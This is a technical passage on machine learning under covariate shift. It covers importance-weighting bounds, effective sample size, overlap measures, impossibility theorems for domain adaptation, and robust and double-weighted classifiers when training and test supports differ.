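In the example, B is 50. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 2.1, which is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1. A second bound uses the average squared weight, or second moment, as well as the maximum:

R(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2B log(1/δ) / 3m + √( 2 E_tr[w²] log(1/δ) / m )

The second moment here is 25.25, and the allowance for error falls to about 0.49. For an unweighted sample of the same size, it would be only 0.08. As m grows, the term with B shrinks faster than the square-root term, so the second moment matters most in large samples. The square-root term is the same as for an unweighted sample of m / E_tr[w²] examples. The effective sample size also approaches m / E_tr[w²] in large samples, because the average weight is 1.

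Cortes and colleagues also show that the error itself, not just the upper bound on it, can grow with the second moment. If B is finite, the weights vary enough and the learner's models include one that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability at least one model's estimate is off by at least √((E_tr[w²] − 1) / 4m).

B is infinite for many pairs of distributions, including two bell curves with the same spread and different centres. The weights for these curves still have a finite second moment, and in that case a guarantee holds with an error that shrinks as m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). But a finite second moment can be very large. For the earlier pair with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 3, it is e⁹, about 8,100, so a thousand training examples are less useful than one test example.

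If the training curve is narrower than the test curve by a factor of √2 or more, the second moment is infinite too. In a two-dimensional experiment with mixtures of bell curves, Cortes and colleagues found that weighted training converged quickly when the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread. When it was 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. They also sorted the weights into quantiles and replaced each weight with its quantile's average, which adds some bias but reduces variance. At the 0.75 ratio, this converged faster than using the exact weights.

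A finite B also limits test error without any weights. Since p_te is at most B × p_tr everywhere, a model's test error is at most B times its training error (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018, *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*). With B = 50, a training error of 0.1% guarantees a test error of at most 5%. The bound helps only when some available model can reach such a low training error, which the straight line fitted to x² could not.

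A problem can be hard even when B is small. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, even with a ratio of at most 2, some finite problems require any algorithm to have a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a trillion inputs, with error and failure probability both set at 0.1, that means roughly 775,000 examples. Pagnoni and colleagues object that the labels in this construction follow no pattern, so the problem would be hard without any shift. Their objection seems right, but the theorem still shows that good coverage cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable. It does not establish how much harder a shift makes a learnable problem.

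### Small differences in many features

Thin coverage is normal when examples have many features, because small differences multiply. Suppose the features are independent yes-or-no answers, each with a 50% probability of "yes" in training and 60% at test time. For one feature, the ratio of test probability to training probability is 1.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", so its second moment (the average of its square) over the training data is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. With p features, the second moment is 1.04^p and the largest ratio is 1.2^p.

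| Features | Second moment of w | Largest ratio B | 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 962 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 6.2 | 676 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 9,100 | 141 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 83 million | 20 |

Every combination of answers is possible in both distributions, so the supports match exactly in every row.

D'Amour and colleagues approached the matter from the other side and asked how much the features can differ if the ratio stays within fixed limits. They compare treated and untreated patients, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions. If the ratio lies between b and B everywhere, the difference between the training and test means, averaged over p features, is at most

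√( λ (1 − b)(B − 1) / p )

where λ is the largest variance of the training features in any direction. For independent yes-or-no features, λ is at most 1/4. If the ratio has to stay between 1/10 and 10, the average difference can be at most 14 percentage points with 100 features and 1.4 points with 10,000.

The bound weakens when the features are strongly correlated, because λ then grows with p. For example, measuring the same quantity a hundred times does not multiply the ratio a hundred times. Coverage can also persist if the two distributions differ only through a few features or a single hidden cause, and the remaining features add no information about which distribution an example came from.

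Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the cases where overlap fails. Trimming changes the population that the estimate describes, and with many features it can remove most of the data. Suppose the best possible classifier can tell treated from untreated patients with 99% accuracy, and the analyst keeps only patients whose probability of treatment lies between 0.1 and 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 10% of the patients remain.

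Another response is to compute the weights from fewer features. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method of this kind for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled test data. Its example has two independent inputs. The first is normally distributed, with a mean and variance that may shift, and the second is uniform on (0,1) in training and on (−1,0) at test time. The supports are disjoint, so every training example has weight zero and the estimated loss is always zero. But if the loss does not depend on the second input, weighting on the first alone gives the right answer.

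In their method, users write "slicing functions" that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", and the weights depend only on the answers. When the slices captured the whole shift without noise, the estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard reweighting. When the slices were noisy and incomplete, the estimates were up to twice as accurate. The table's last row has 100 features and an effective sample size of 20. If only five of those features affected the loss, weighting on those five would raise the effective sample size to about 820.

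This approach depends on knowing which features matter. If the user leaves out a relevant feature that shifts, the estimate is biased, and the slices must still have overlapping supports. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) instead estimate the overlap with classifiers that distinguish the two domains, then use that estimate in a bound on test performance.

### Measuring how thin the coverage is

The second moment already gives a graded answer to the question of overlap. The chi-squared divergence, which the earlier example of an adversary used to define its ball, is

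χ² = E_tr[(w − 1)²] = E_tr[w²] − 1

so a large sample of m examples is worth about m / (1 + χ²). It is 0 for identical distributions, 24.25 for the example with 1% of training inputs on the right, and infinite if any test probability falls outside the training support.

The second moment of the ratio of test density to training density can be infinite even when learning is possible. Suppose the training density on [0,2] is x/2, so that training inputs become rarer towards 0, and test inputs are uniform on the same interval. The ratio is 1/x, and its second moment under the training distribution is infinite. A learner can still predict near 0 if labels vary smoothly with inputs, because a training example slightly to the right is almost as informative as one at the test point.

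Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure coverage by the probability of small neighbourhoods. Their transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P_tr(ball) ≥ C · P_te(ball) · (r/Δ)^γ

for every ball of radius r centred on a test input, apart from a set of test inputs with probability zero. Δ is the diameter of the input space. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. In the example with density x/2, a ball of radius r around 0 has training probability r²/4 and test probability r/2. Their quotient shrinks in proportion to r, so γ = 1.

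The exponent γ determines how useful the training data are. If there is one input, the probability of a label changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and test inputs are spread fairly evenly over their support, then n training examples are about as useful as n^(3/(3+γ)) labelled test examples, ignoring constants. Ten thousand training examples are then about as useful as 10,000 test examples at γ = 0, 1,000 at γ = 1 and 100 at γ = 3. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the closest examples, achieves this rate. No method can improve on it, even one that knows both input distributions, so more unlabelled data would not change the rate.

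The transfer exponent γ is a worst case over test inputs, so it is infinite if even 0.1% of the test probability lies outside the training support, just as it is when the supports are disjoint. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) averages the ratio of ball probabilities instead, which gives sharper rates.

According to *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026), both measures become infinite when the inputs have no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov proposes the transfer function E_te[p_tr(x)^(−γ)], which is large when test inputs often fall where the training density is low. How fast the error shrinks as data is added depends on how large γ can be before this function becomes infinite. For example, suppose the inputs are exponentially distributed waiting times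 with a mean of 1 in training and 2 in testing. The limit is then γ = 1/2, and for a function that changes at a limited rate, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−2/3) without the shift. Zamolodtchikov also finds that in some cases, combining training data with labelled test data gives a faster rate than using either alone.

A different approach is to measure overlap only for the functions that a learner considers plausible. One can write chi-squared as the largest value, over all functions f, of

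(E_te[f] − E_tr[f])² / Var_tr(f)

*Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) restricts the function f in the chi-squared divergence to a chosen class. In the partial-overlap row, where training inputs are uniform on [0,2] and test inputs on [1,3], the ordinary chi-squared is infinite. If f must be a straight line, the restricted value is the squared difference in means, 1, divided by the training variance, 1/3, which gives 3. The weights 3x − 2 make the training average of any straight line equal its test average, though some of the weights are negative. Their second moment is 4, so 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of 250.

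This requires an assumption about f beyond 2, where there are no training data. Under a weaker assumption, some bias remains whatever weights are used. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) uses the minimum bias as a measure of how badly overlap fails. If f can change by at most L per unit of distance, the minimum is L/4 in this example, because half of the test inputs lie beyond 2 and their average distance from 2 is 1/2.

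Coverage can also be thin in a geometric sense, when the test inputs lie on a line or surface inside a much larger training support. A line has no area, so a test distribution on a line through a square has no density ratio to a training distribution spread over the whole square. The transfer exponent still works, and equals the difference in dimension, here 1. Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface, however. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, allow the test inputs to lie within a small distance ρ of a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. If ρ is small enough, n training examples are worth about

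n^((2β+d)/(2β+D))

labelled test examples, where β measures the smoothness of the function to be learned. With D = 5, d = 2 and β = 2.5, the values in one of their simulations, 10,000 training examples are worth about 630. Above a threshold that falls as the samples grow, ρ starts to affect the rate. Each labelled test example then counts for as much as ρ^(−(D−d)) training examples, or 8 if ρ = 1/2, because test examples crowd together near the surface.

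In another simulation, the researchers drew training inputs uniformly from the five-dimensional cube [0,1]⁵ and test inputs from [−0.5,0.5]⁵. The training cube covers half of the test range along each coordinate, but only 1/32 of the test cube's volume. They estimated a function at one point with up to 10,000 training examples and up to 100,000 labelled test examples, repeating each setting 100 times. At a point in both cubes, adding the training data reduced the error substantially, especially when there were few test examples. At a point they describe as outside the training support, it made no difference. The coordinates they print for that point lie inside the training cube, presumably because of a misprint. The result is expected because their estimator uses only examples in a small window around the point. Far enough outside the training support, that window contains no training examples,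 however large the training set is.

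## Test inputs that the training data never contain

More training data makes a reweighted estimate less noisy when some test inputs are rare in the training distribution, but it doesn't help with test inputs outside the training support, which the estimate leaves out.

### The missing part of the risk

Once an uncovered part exists, the risk is a sum of two integrals:

R(f) = ∫ over S_te ∩ S_tr of p_te · ℓ + ∫ over S_te ∖ S_tr of p_te · ℓ

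By the reweighting identity, the first integral equals the weighted training average E_tr[w ℓ], since surplus cases have weight zero. The second covers the uncovered part, where the test density is positive, so it is positive whenever the loss is. Fang and colleagues conclude that in both the wider-test and partial-overlap cases

E_tr[w ℓ] < R(f) for every model f

The proof needs a loss that is always above zero. Cross-entropy meets this condition as long as the network's scores stay finite. The 0-or-1 loss does not, because a model that is right on the whole uncovered part has no loss there, which makes the two sides equal.

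In the wider-test row of the earlier table, with training inputs on [0,1] and test inputs on [0,2], every training example has weight 1/2. A model with a loss of 1 everywhere has a risk of 1, but the reweighted estimate is 1/2. In the partial-overlap row, the weights are 0 on [0,1) and 1 on [1,2], and the estimate for the same model is again 1/2. In general, the estimate is lower than the risk by (1 − c) times the average loss on the uncovered part.

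Rescaling the weights to average 1 turns the estimate into the average loss on the covered part. That gives the right answer here only because the loss is the same everywhere. If the loss in the wider-test row were 0.1 on [0,1] and 0.3 on (1,2], the raw estimate would be 0.05, the rescaled estimate 0.1 and the true risk 0.2. Kernel mean matching and KLIEP would also give roughly 0.1. If the loss on (1,2] is known only to lie between 0 and 1, the risk could be anything from 0.05 to 0.55.

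An underestimate of the risk can still be good enough for training. If it were half the risk for every model, the same model would minimise both. Fang and colleagues therefore distinguish an objective that equals the risk from one that only has the same best model. They use a small example to show that a reweighted objective may or may not have the same best model as the risk.

### The four-square example

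The example has four squares with sides of length 1, arranged in a two-by-two grid with a gap of 0.1 between neighbours. Points are spread evenly within each square, and all points in the same square have the same colour, red or blue, which the model must predict. Training data come only from the two left squares, the top one red and the bottom one blue. Test data come equally from all four squares, so c is 1/2.

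The right squares can be labelled in two ways. In the matching labelling, the top right square is red and the bottom right is blue, as on the left. In the checkerboard labelling, the two right colours are swapped. Fang and colleagues used 200 training points and 4 labelled validation points: one random point from each left square and the centre of each right square.

On the left squares, the training density is 1/2 and the test density is 1/4. Every training example therefore has weight 1/2, so the reweighted objective is half the ordinary training loss under both labelings. A model that minimises this objective separates red from blue on the left, most simply with a straight horizontal boundary. If that boundary extends to the right, it classifies all four squares correctly under the matching labeling. Under the checkerboard labeling, it misclassifies both right squares, so its accuracy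 is 0.5, which is chance level.

Experiments with dynamic importance weighting were consistent with this. The method did very well on the matching labeling, where it beat a model trained on the 4 validation points alone, but it did worse than that model on the checkerboard. Two of the validation points had the correct colours for the right-hand squares, but dynamic weighting uses validation points only to weight training examples, and no training example lies on the right. Fang and colleagues note that methods that learn the weights by lowering the validation loss have a similar problem.

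They prove that, under the matching labeling, the model that minimises the reweighted objective is the right one, but the proof assumes that a model extends what it has learned in the simplest way. The objective doesn't require this, so success depends on how the model happens to extend beyond the training support. A model that is right on the left and wrong on the right minimises the objective equally well, and a model that tended to alternate colours would succeed on the checkerboard and fail on the matching labeling.

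### Two labelings that fit equally well

The same problem arises for any binary classifier. Let U be the set of uncovered test inputs, which has test probability 1 − c. Take any rule g that labels each input 0 or 1, and let g′ be the rule that agrees with g outside U and gives the opposite label inside it. No training example falls in U, so both rules fit the training data equally well. At each input in U, a classifier f agrees with exactly one of them, so its error rates there add up to a fixed total:

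P_te(x in U, f(x) ≠ g(x)) + P_te(x in U, f(x) ≠ g′(x)) = 1 − c

At least one of the two terms must be (1 − c)/2 or more, so any binary classifier errs on at least that share of test cases under one of the rules. Errors on the covered part can only add to this share. If the learner makes random choices, the same bound holds for its expected error.

In the four-square example, the horizontal boundary has an error rate of 0 under one labeling and 1/2 under the other, and these add up to 1 − c = 1/2. A model that guessed at random on the right would have an error rate of 1/4 under both labelings. The bound is also 1/4 for the wider-test and partial-overlap intervals, and 1/2 for disjoint supports. With k possible labels, one can compare k rules, no two of which give the same label to any input in U, and the bound becomes (1 − 1/k)(1 − c). For ten classes and c = 1/2, the bound is 45%.

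*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail when the training support is infinite but incomplete. For example, a learner trained only on even numbers could see infinitely many labeled examples and still know nothing about the labels of odd numbers.

The gap also affects general error bounds. One such bound limits the test error to the sum of the training error, a distance between the input distributions, and the average disagreement between the training and test labelling rules. The average is taken over training or test inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this disagreement is undefined at an input that only one distribution can produce. The average over training inputs is therefore still well defined in the wider-test row, but neither average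 is well defined in the partial-overlap row. Their alternative pairs training inputs with mostly nearby test inputs and compares the labels within each pair. This works for any supports, but estimating it requires labels from the test distribution.

The two-labelings bound describes a worst case, which may be too pessimistic because real labels rarely reverse at the edge of the training data. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, average over plausible problems instead. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over combinations of training inputs, test inputs and labelling rules. Even with unlimited samples, the learner observes the rule only on the training support. Elsewhere it can do no better than predict the most probable label, which gives an expected error of

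1 − E_te[ max over y of ρ(y | x) ]

where ρ(y | x) is the probability of label y at input x, given the prior and all the data. In the wider-test row, the labels on [0,1] are known. If both labels are equally probable beyond 1, the expected error is 1/4, the same as the worst-case bound. If one label is 90% probable there, the expected error falls to 0.05. But the 90% comes partly from the prior, and no training example can show whether the prior is right about inputs beyond 1.

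### What unlabelled test inputs add

Unlabelled test inputs can show where the uncovered part is and how much probability it has, but not which labels belong there. The rules g and g′ are consistent with the same test inputs, so those inputs don't help a learner choose between them.

A model could hedge by listing several possible labels for each input. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies lists that must contain the true label at a stated rate for every class. Its impossibility proof compares two test distributions with the same inputs, one where every input in some region belongs to a particular class and one where none does. Lists valid for both must include that class across most of the region, even if it never occurs there. Under joint shift, the same problem can arise even where the training data cover the inputs,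 because the labels may have changed.

Unlabelled test inputs are more useful when the training data do cover the test data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example with three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1. Training inputs are equally likely to be any of the three. Half of the test inputs are at 0, and the other half are either all at −1 or all at 1. A linear classifier cuts the line once and gives one label to each side, so it cannot get all three points right. The training data don't show which outer point appears in the test data, so any linear classifier chosen from them alone has an error rate of at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. A few unlabelled test inputs would show which point it is.

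*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a general method for such problems. The method first labels the test inputs with a learner that may use any rule, such as nearest neighbours, and then fits the simpler classifier to the labelled inputs. This works only if the first learner's labels are accurate, which requires informative training examples near the test inputs.

### The impossibility theorems

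Theorists have asked whether extra assumptions about the two distributions could make up for the missing labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled training examples, unlabelled test inputs and a known class of models. They examine three assumptions:

- covariate shift
- similar inputs: the two distributions give nearly the same probability to any region where two models in the class disagree
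- a shared good model: some model in the class has low error on both distributions

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good model are enough together. For any model h in the class,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ

where d is the largest difference in probability over those regions of disagreement, and λ is the smallest total of training and test error that any one model achieves. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. With covariate shift and only one of the other two, some problems leave every learner with a test error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2, however many examples it has.

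The constructions use threshold models, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. A simple example shows why training and test inputs need to be similar. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0,1], with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 again above 0.9. Test inputs are uniform on [0.9,1] and all have label 1. Ordinary training gives a cut-off of 0.7, which is wrong on a tenth of the training inputs and on every test input. Reweighting uses only the training examples above 0.9, so it gives a cut-off of 1 and makes no test errors. If the test labels were all 0 instead, ordinary training would make no test errors and reweighting would be wrong on every test input.

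That second version violates covariate shift, because the training labels above 0.9 are all 1. To restore it, the proof replaces the interval above 0.9 with a row of closely spaced points. Of these, only the odd-numbered points occur in training and only the even-numbered ones at test time. The even-numbered points can therefore all have label 1 or all have label 0 without contradicting any training example. In both cases, some cut-off does well on both the training and test inputs. If the test labels are 1, a cut-off of 1 gets them all right and has a training error of about 0.2. If they are 0, a cut-off of 0.7 gets them all right and has a training error of about 0.1.

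In the proof that a shared good model is necessary, training and test points alternate across the whole of [0,1], and every training point has label 0. With 100 points of each kind, the two distributions differ by at most 0.01 on any interval. But the test labels could all be 1, and then the best threshold for the training data is wrong on at least 99% of test inputs.

In both constructions, the supports are disjoint, so c is 0 and the two-labelings bound gives the same minimum error of 1/2. But disjoint supports alone don't make learning impossible. If a shared good model exists for the 100 alternating points, the error bound applies with d = 0.01. Assuming such a model exists rules out the opposite labeling, but the learner cannot check this assumption without some test labels.

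Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would behave the same way with shared supports if every missing point had a tiny probability in training. For instance, if each of the 100 test points had a training probability of one in a billion, a million training examples would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. But a larger sample would eventually include them, so the difficulty would depend on the sample size, unlike in the disjoint version.

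In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) address shared supports directly and prove the square-root bound from the discussion of thin coverage. The bound holds even when the density ratio is at most 2, the shift is covariate shift, the inputs are perfectly similar and the learner knows that all test labels are the same. Because the labels are all the same, a single labelled test example would solve the problem.

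A test input whose label is known is hard to find. In the underlying construction, half of the possible inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no pattern. Training inputs come from both halves, but test inputs come from only one. To learn which one, the learner needs an input that occurs in both the training and test samples. With a trillion possible inputs and 387,500 examples in each sample, the expected number of matches is only about 0.15.

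A second version of the theorem limits how fast labels can change. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube and the label changes by at most L per unit of distance, the total number of examples must be at least

√( (L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ)) )

where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With L = 9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is only 8 examples in two dimensions but about 775,000 in twelve. The factor (L + 1)^d is the number of points on a grid with spacing 1/L, and a rule that obeys the limit can still give each of these points any label. The objection of Pagnoni and colleagues to patternless labels therefore still applies in high dimensions.

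Ben-David and Urner also give conditions under which most of the large sample can be unlabelled test inputs. The method divides the cube into small boxes, discards training examples from boxes that contain no test input, and fits a model to the rest. The training data must cover the boxes adequately, and labels must not change close to a test input. If a box contains test inputs but no training examples, the model has no labelled data to fit there.

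### Information that removes the ambiguity

A learner needs more information to escape the two-labelings argument, and labels from the uncovered part are the most direct kind. In the four-square example, a learner that trains on the colours at the centres of the right squares can tell the matching labeling from the checkerboard.

Structural assumptions can also rule out one of the labelings. If a single straight line must separate red from blue, the checkerboard is impossible. But the assumption must be strong enough to determine the labels in the uncovered part. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example where it is too weak. A straight line through the origin separates the classes, the training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. The points v and −v must have different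 labels, but the labels of u and −u give no information about which is which.

Kalai and Kanade describe guarantees for arbitrary covariate shift when the learner can abstain and has unlabelled test inputs. But inputs outside the training support become a problem again if the model must answer often. Suppose a model must answer at least a share β of test inputs, with an error rate of at most α among its answers. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves that no procedure can reliably certify that a model meets both requirements if more than 1 − (1 − α)β of the test probability lies outside the training support, whatever the sample size. For β = 90% and α = 10%, the limit is 19%. At that limit, the training support covers only 81 of every 100 test inputs, so at least 9 of the 90 required answers are for uncovered inputs. All 9 could be wrong, which would already be a 10% error rate.

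## Why partial overlap is hard, and weighting on both sides

Partial overlap combines two earlier problems, and a learner can't treat them separately because one model has to make predictions for both parts of the test data. The training data cover the first part and also include surplus cases outside the test support, as in wider training. The second part has no labelled counterparts in the training data, as in the wider-test case. How the learner uses the surplus cases also changes its predictions on this uncovered part.

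### Surplus data and missing labels

In the partial-overlap row of the first table, training inputs are uniform on [0,2] and test inputs on [1,3]. Suppose again that the label is y = x² on the training interval and the model is a straight line. Ordinary training gives the line 2x − 2/3, which compromises between fitting [1,2] and fitting the surplus inputs below 1. Reweighting gives the surplus inputs zero weight and produces the line 3x − 13/6.

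No training example shows what the labels do beyond 2. They might continue as x², or they might level off at 4. The average squared errors are:

| Line | Covered part | Uncovered part, label x² | Uncovered part, label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 4.76 | 0.44 |
| Reweighted, 3x − 13/6 | 0.006 | 1.34 | 2.53 |

Reweighting reduces the error on the covered part by a factor of 16. If the labels continue as x², it also reduces the error over the whole test distribution, from 2.42 to 0.67. But if the labels level off, the overall error rises from 0.27 to 1.27, because the steeper line overshoots. Ignoring the surplus training data would have been the right choice if the training data had covered the whole test range, but here whether it helps depends on labels the learner doesn't have.

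If the model can represent the true rule, the surplus data do no such harm and can even help. When the true relation is a straight line plus random noise, discarding the inputs below 1 halves both the number of examples and the range they span. This makes the variance of the estimated slope eight times as large, and predictions beyond 2 depend heavily on the slope.

### Two incomplete ratios

On these intervals, the density ratio w is undefined on (2,3]. The inverse ratio, v = p_tr/p_te, has the opposite gap: it is undefined on [0,1), 1 on [1,2] and 0 on (2,3]. It has its own version of the reweighting identity:

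E_te[v g] = E_tr[g]

for any function g of the input and label, under covariate shift. This version requires the test support to contain the training support. With partial overlap, both identities fail. If g = 1 everywhere, E_tr[w g] and E_te[v g] are both 1/2 instead of 1.

Pairing training inputs with test inputs, as Chen and Xia do, avoids ratios but can be ambiguous. On these intervals, one could move every training input to the right by 1, or leave those in [1,2] alone and move the others by 2, and the average distance would be 1 either way. Suppose the label is 1 on [1,2] and 0 elsewhere, in both training and test. Moving everything by 1 pairs each input with one that has the opposite label, so the labelling rule appears to have reversed, whereas leaving the overlap alone shows no change. Chen and Xia prove that adding an entropy term to the optimal transport objective makes the best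 pairing unique.

### Locating the overlap

In real data, the boundaries of the overlap are not marked. If a learner places the upper edge at 2.2 instead of 2, it wrongly treats a tenth of the test inputs as covered. If it places the edge at 1.8, it gives up usable labels for another tenth.

When densities never reach zero, the overlap also depends on how it is defined. Mishra and Liu count an input as part of the overlap if both densities exceed a chosen minimum. For the earlier bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 3, a minimum of 0.02 puts 28% of the test probability in the overlap. A minimum of 0.05 puts 15% there, and anything above 0.13 leaves no overlap.

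Mishra and Liu's method for bounding test error shows why the location matters. It builds on an older method that trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. The more the critic can disagree, the higher the bound. On [1,2], the two densities are equal, so disagreement there adds as much to one term as it takes from the other and leaves the objective unchanged. Their method discounts disagreement in the estimated overlap. An ideal critic then disagrees only on (2,3], and the bound is the training error plus 1/2, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the original model makes no more errors in the overlap at test time than in training.

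### A classifier that becomes uncertain

Reweighting adjusts how much each training example counts. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, instead adjust how confident the model is at each test input. Their robust bias-aware classifier outputs a probability for each label and is scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label.

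In this approach, training is a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses label probabilities to minimise the log loss on the test distribution, and the adversary chooses the true label probabilities to maximise it. The adversary's choice must match certain statistics of the training data, such as the average of the label times the input. The learner's best strategy is to be as uncertain as possible on the test inputs while matching the same statistics.

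Let f(x, y) be the list of statistics and θ the multipliers that enforce the match. At each input, the learner maximises

p_te(x) · H(P(·|x)) + p_tr(x) · Σ_y P(y|x) θ·f(x, y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all labels are equally probable. The entropy term carries the test density because the loss is an average over test inputs, and the other term carries the training density because the statistics come from training. Dividing by p_te(x) and solving gives

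P(y|x) ∝ exp( v(x) · θ·f(x, y) )

With v = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary logistic regression. Where v is 0, every label gets the same probability. In the wider-test row, v is 2 on [0,1] and 0 on (1,2], so the classifier gives each label a probability of 50% on the uncovered part instead of extending the pattern from [0,1].

Fitting θ requires no test labels. The gradient of the test log-likelihood is the difference between the average of the statistics over the training data and the average of the model's predictions of them over the training inputs. The inverse ratio cancels in these averages, though the learner still needs it to compute the predictions. The cancellation works only if the test support contains the training support, which is the reverse of the condition for reweighting.

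Surplus data violate that condition. As the test density approaches zero, v grows without limit and the predictions become extremely certain. The classifier can then match the training statistics through highly certain predictions where there are almost no test inputs, while its predictions elsewhere remain uncertain. Liu and Ziebart describe this as "pushing" certainty away from the test distribution.

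Suppose we change the interval example so that 0.1% of test inputs fall in [0,1). Then v is 500 there, about 1 on [1,2] and 0 on (2,3]. Suppose also that the true probability of label 1 is 75% everywhere, and that the only statistic is the average label in training. The classifier matches this average by giving label 1 a probability of 99.7% on [0,1) and 50.3% on [1,2], so its predictions are almost uninformative for nearly all test inputs.

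Adding the average label on [1,2] as another statistic would restore the 75% there, but choosing that statistic requires knowing where the overlap is. More generally, richer statistics limit how much certainty can move. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) uses kernels to supply many more statistics. The kernel version outperformed competing methods on artificially biased datasets and on some with natural shifts.

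A user can also assume that the training statistics hold beyond the region the training inputs cover. In Liu and Ziebart's illustrations, broader assumptions reduced the uncertainty on test inputs. At the extreme, if the user assumes the reweighted training statistics hold on the whole test distribution, the method becomes reweighted logistic regression, so reweighting makes an especially strong assumption about what carries over from training to test.

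Liu and Ziebart tested their classifier on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples and unbiased test samples from each. They measured log loss in bits, so a 50–50 prediction always scores 1. The robust classifier averaged below 1 on all four datasets. Ordinary and reweighted logistic regression were both significantly above 1 on three, even with heavy regularisation. On the fourth, Nursery, the patterns these two methods learned did carry over to the test data, and both beat the robust classifier.

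Log loss favours hedging, since giving the true label a 1% probability results in a loss of 6.6 bits. The experimental design also suits the method, because an unbiased test sample can include anything that a biased training sample does. The experiments therefore don't test how the method handles training data outside the test support. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) extends the same game to deep networks.

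### Weights for both training and test data

Reweighting puts weights on training data and the robust classifier puts them on test data. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, do both. They look for a training weight β(x) and a test weight α(x) such that

E_te[α g] = E_tr[β g]

for every function g. Under covariate shift, it is enough that α p_te = β p_tr at every input. For any positive cap C, they choose

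β(x) = min( p_te(x)/p_tr(x), C )

α(x) = min( C · p_tr(x)/p_te(x), 1 )

Multiplying β by p_tr gives min(p_te, C p_tr), and so does multiplying α by p_te. This quantity is well defined everywhere, whatever the supports. It is zero on both the surplus part and the uncovered part, so the two weighted densities match there too.

For the partial-overlap intervals with C = 1, the weights are:

| Inputs | Training density | Test density | β | α |
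|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1), surplus | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | no test inputs |
| [1,2], covered | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,3], uncovered | 0 | 1/2 | no training inputs | 0 |

Both weighted averages now cover [1,2] alone. With g = 1, both equal 1/2, which is the covered fraction.

If C is at least the largest density ratio, every α is 1 and β is the ordinary ratio, as in reweighting. If C is no larger than the smallest ratio, β is constant and α is proportional to v, as in the robust classifier up to a scale factor. With partial overlap, neither case is possible, because the ratio is 0 on the surplus part and has no finite value on the uncovered part.

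### The minimax classifier

Given the weights, the method trains a minimax risk classifier, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. Let Φ(x, y) be a list of features of an input-label pair. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute τ, the average of β(x)Φ(x, y) over the training examples.
2. Consider every distribution that has the test distribution's inputs and for which the average of α(x)Φ(x, y) is within a tolerance λ of τ.
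3. Find the label probabilities h(y|x) that minimise the worst expected loss over that set.

The final step is a convex optimisation problem that needs only unlabelled test inputs. For the log loss, the solution is

h(y|x) ∝ exp( α(x) Φ(x, y)·μ )

where μ is the vector of fitted parameters. Where α is 0, the average in step 2 doesn't constrain the labels, so the adversary can choose them freely and the learner's best response is to give all labels equal probability. In the interval example with two labels, the uncovered half contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the worst-case error, the same as the two-labelings bound.

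A user who wants a single answer takes the label with the highest h(y|x). Multiplying all the scores at an input by the same positive α doesn't change which is highest, so Segovia-Martín and colleagues drop α and choose the label with the largest Φ(x, y)·μ. The classifier can then label new inputs without their weights. But the labels on (2,3] are still extrapolated from [1,2], as they would be with reweighting, and the test weight only makes the reported probabilities 50–50.

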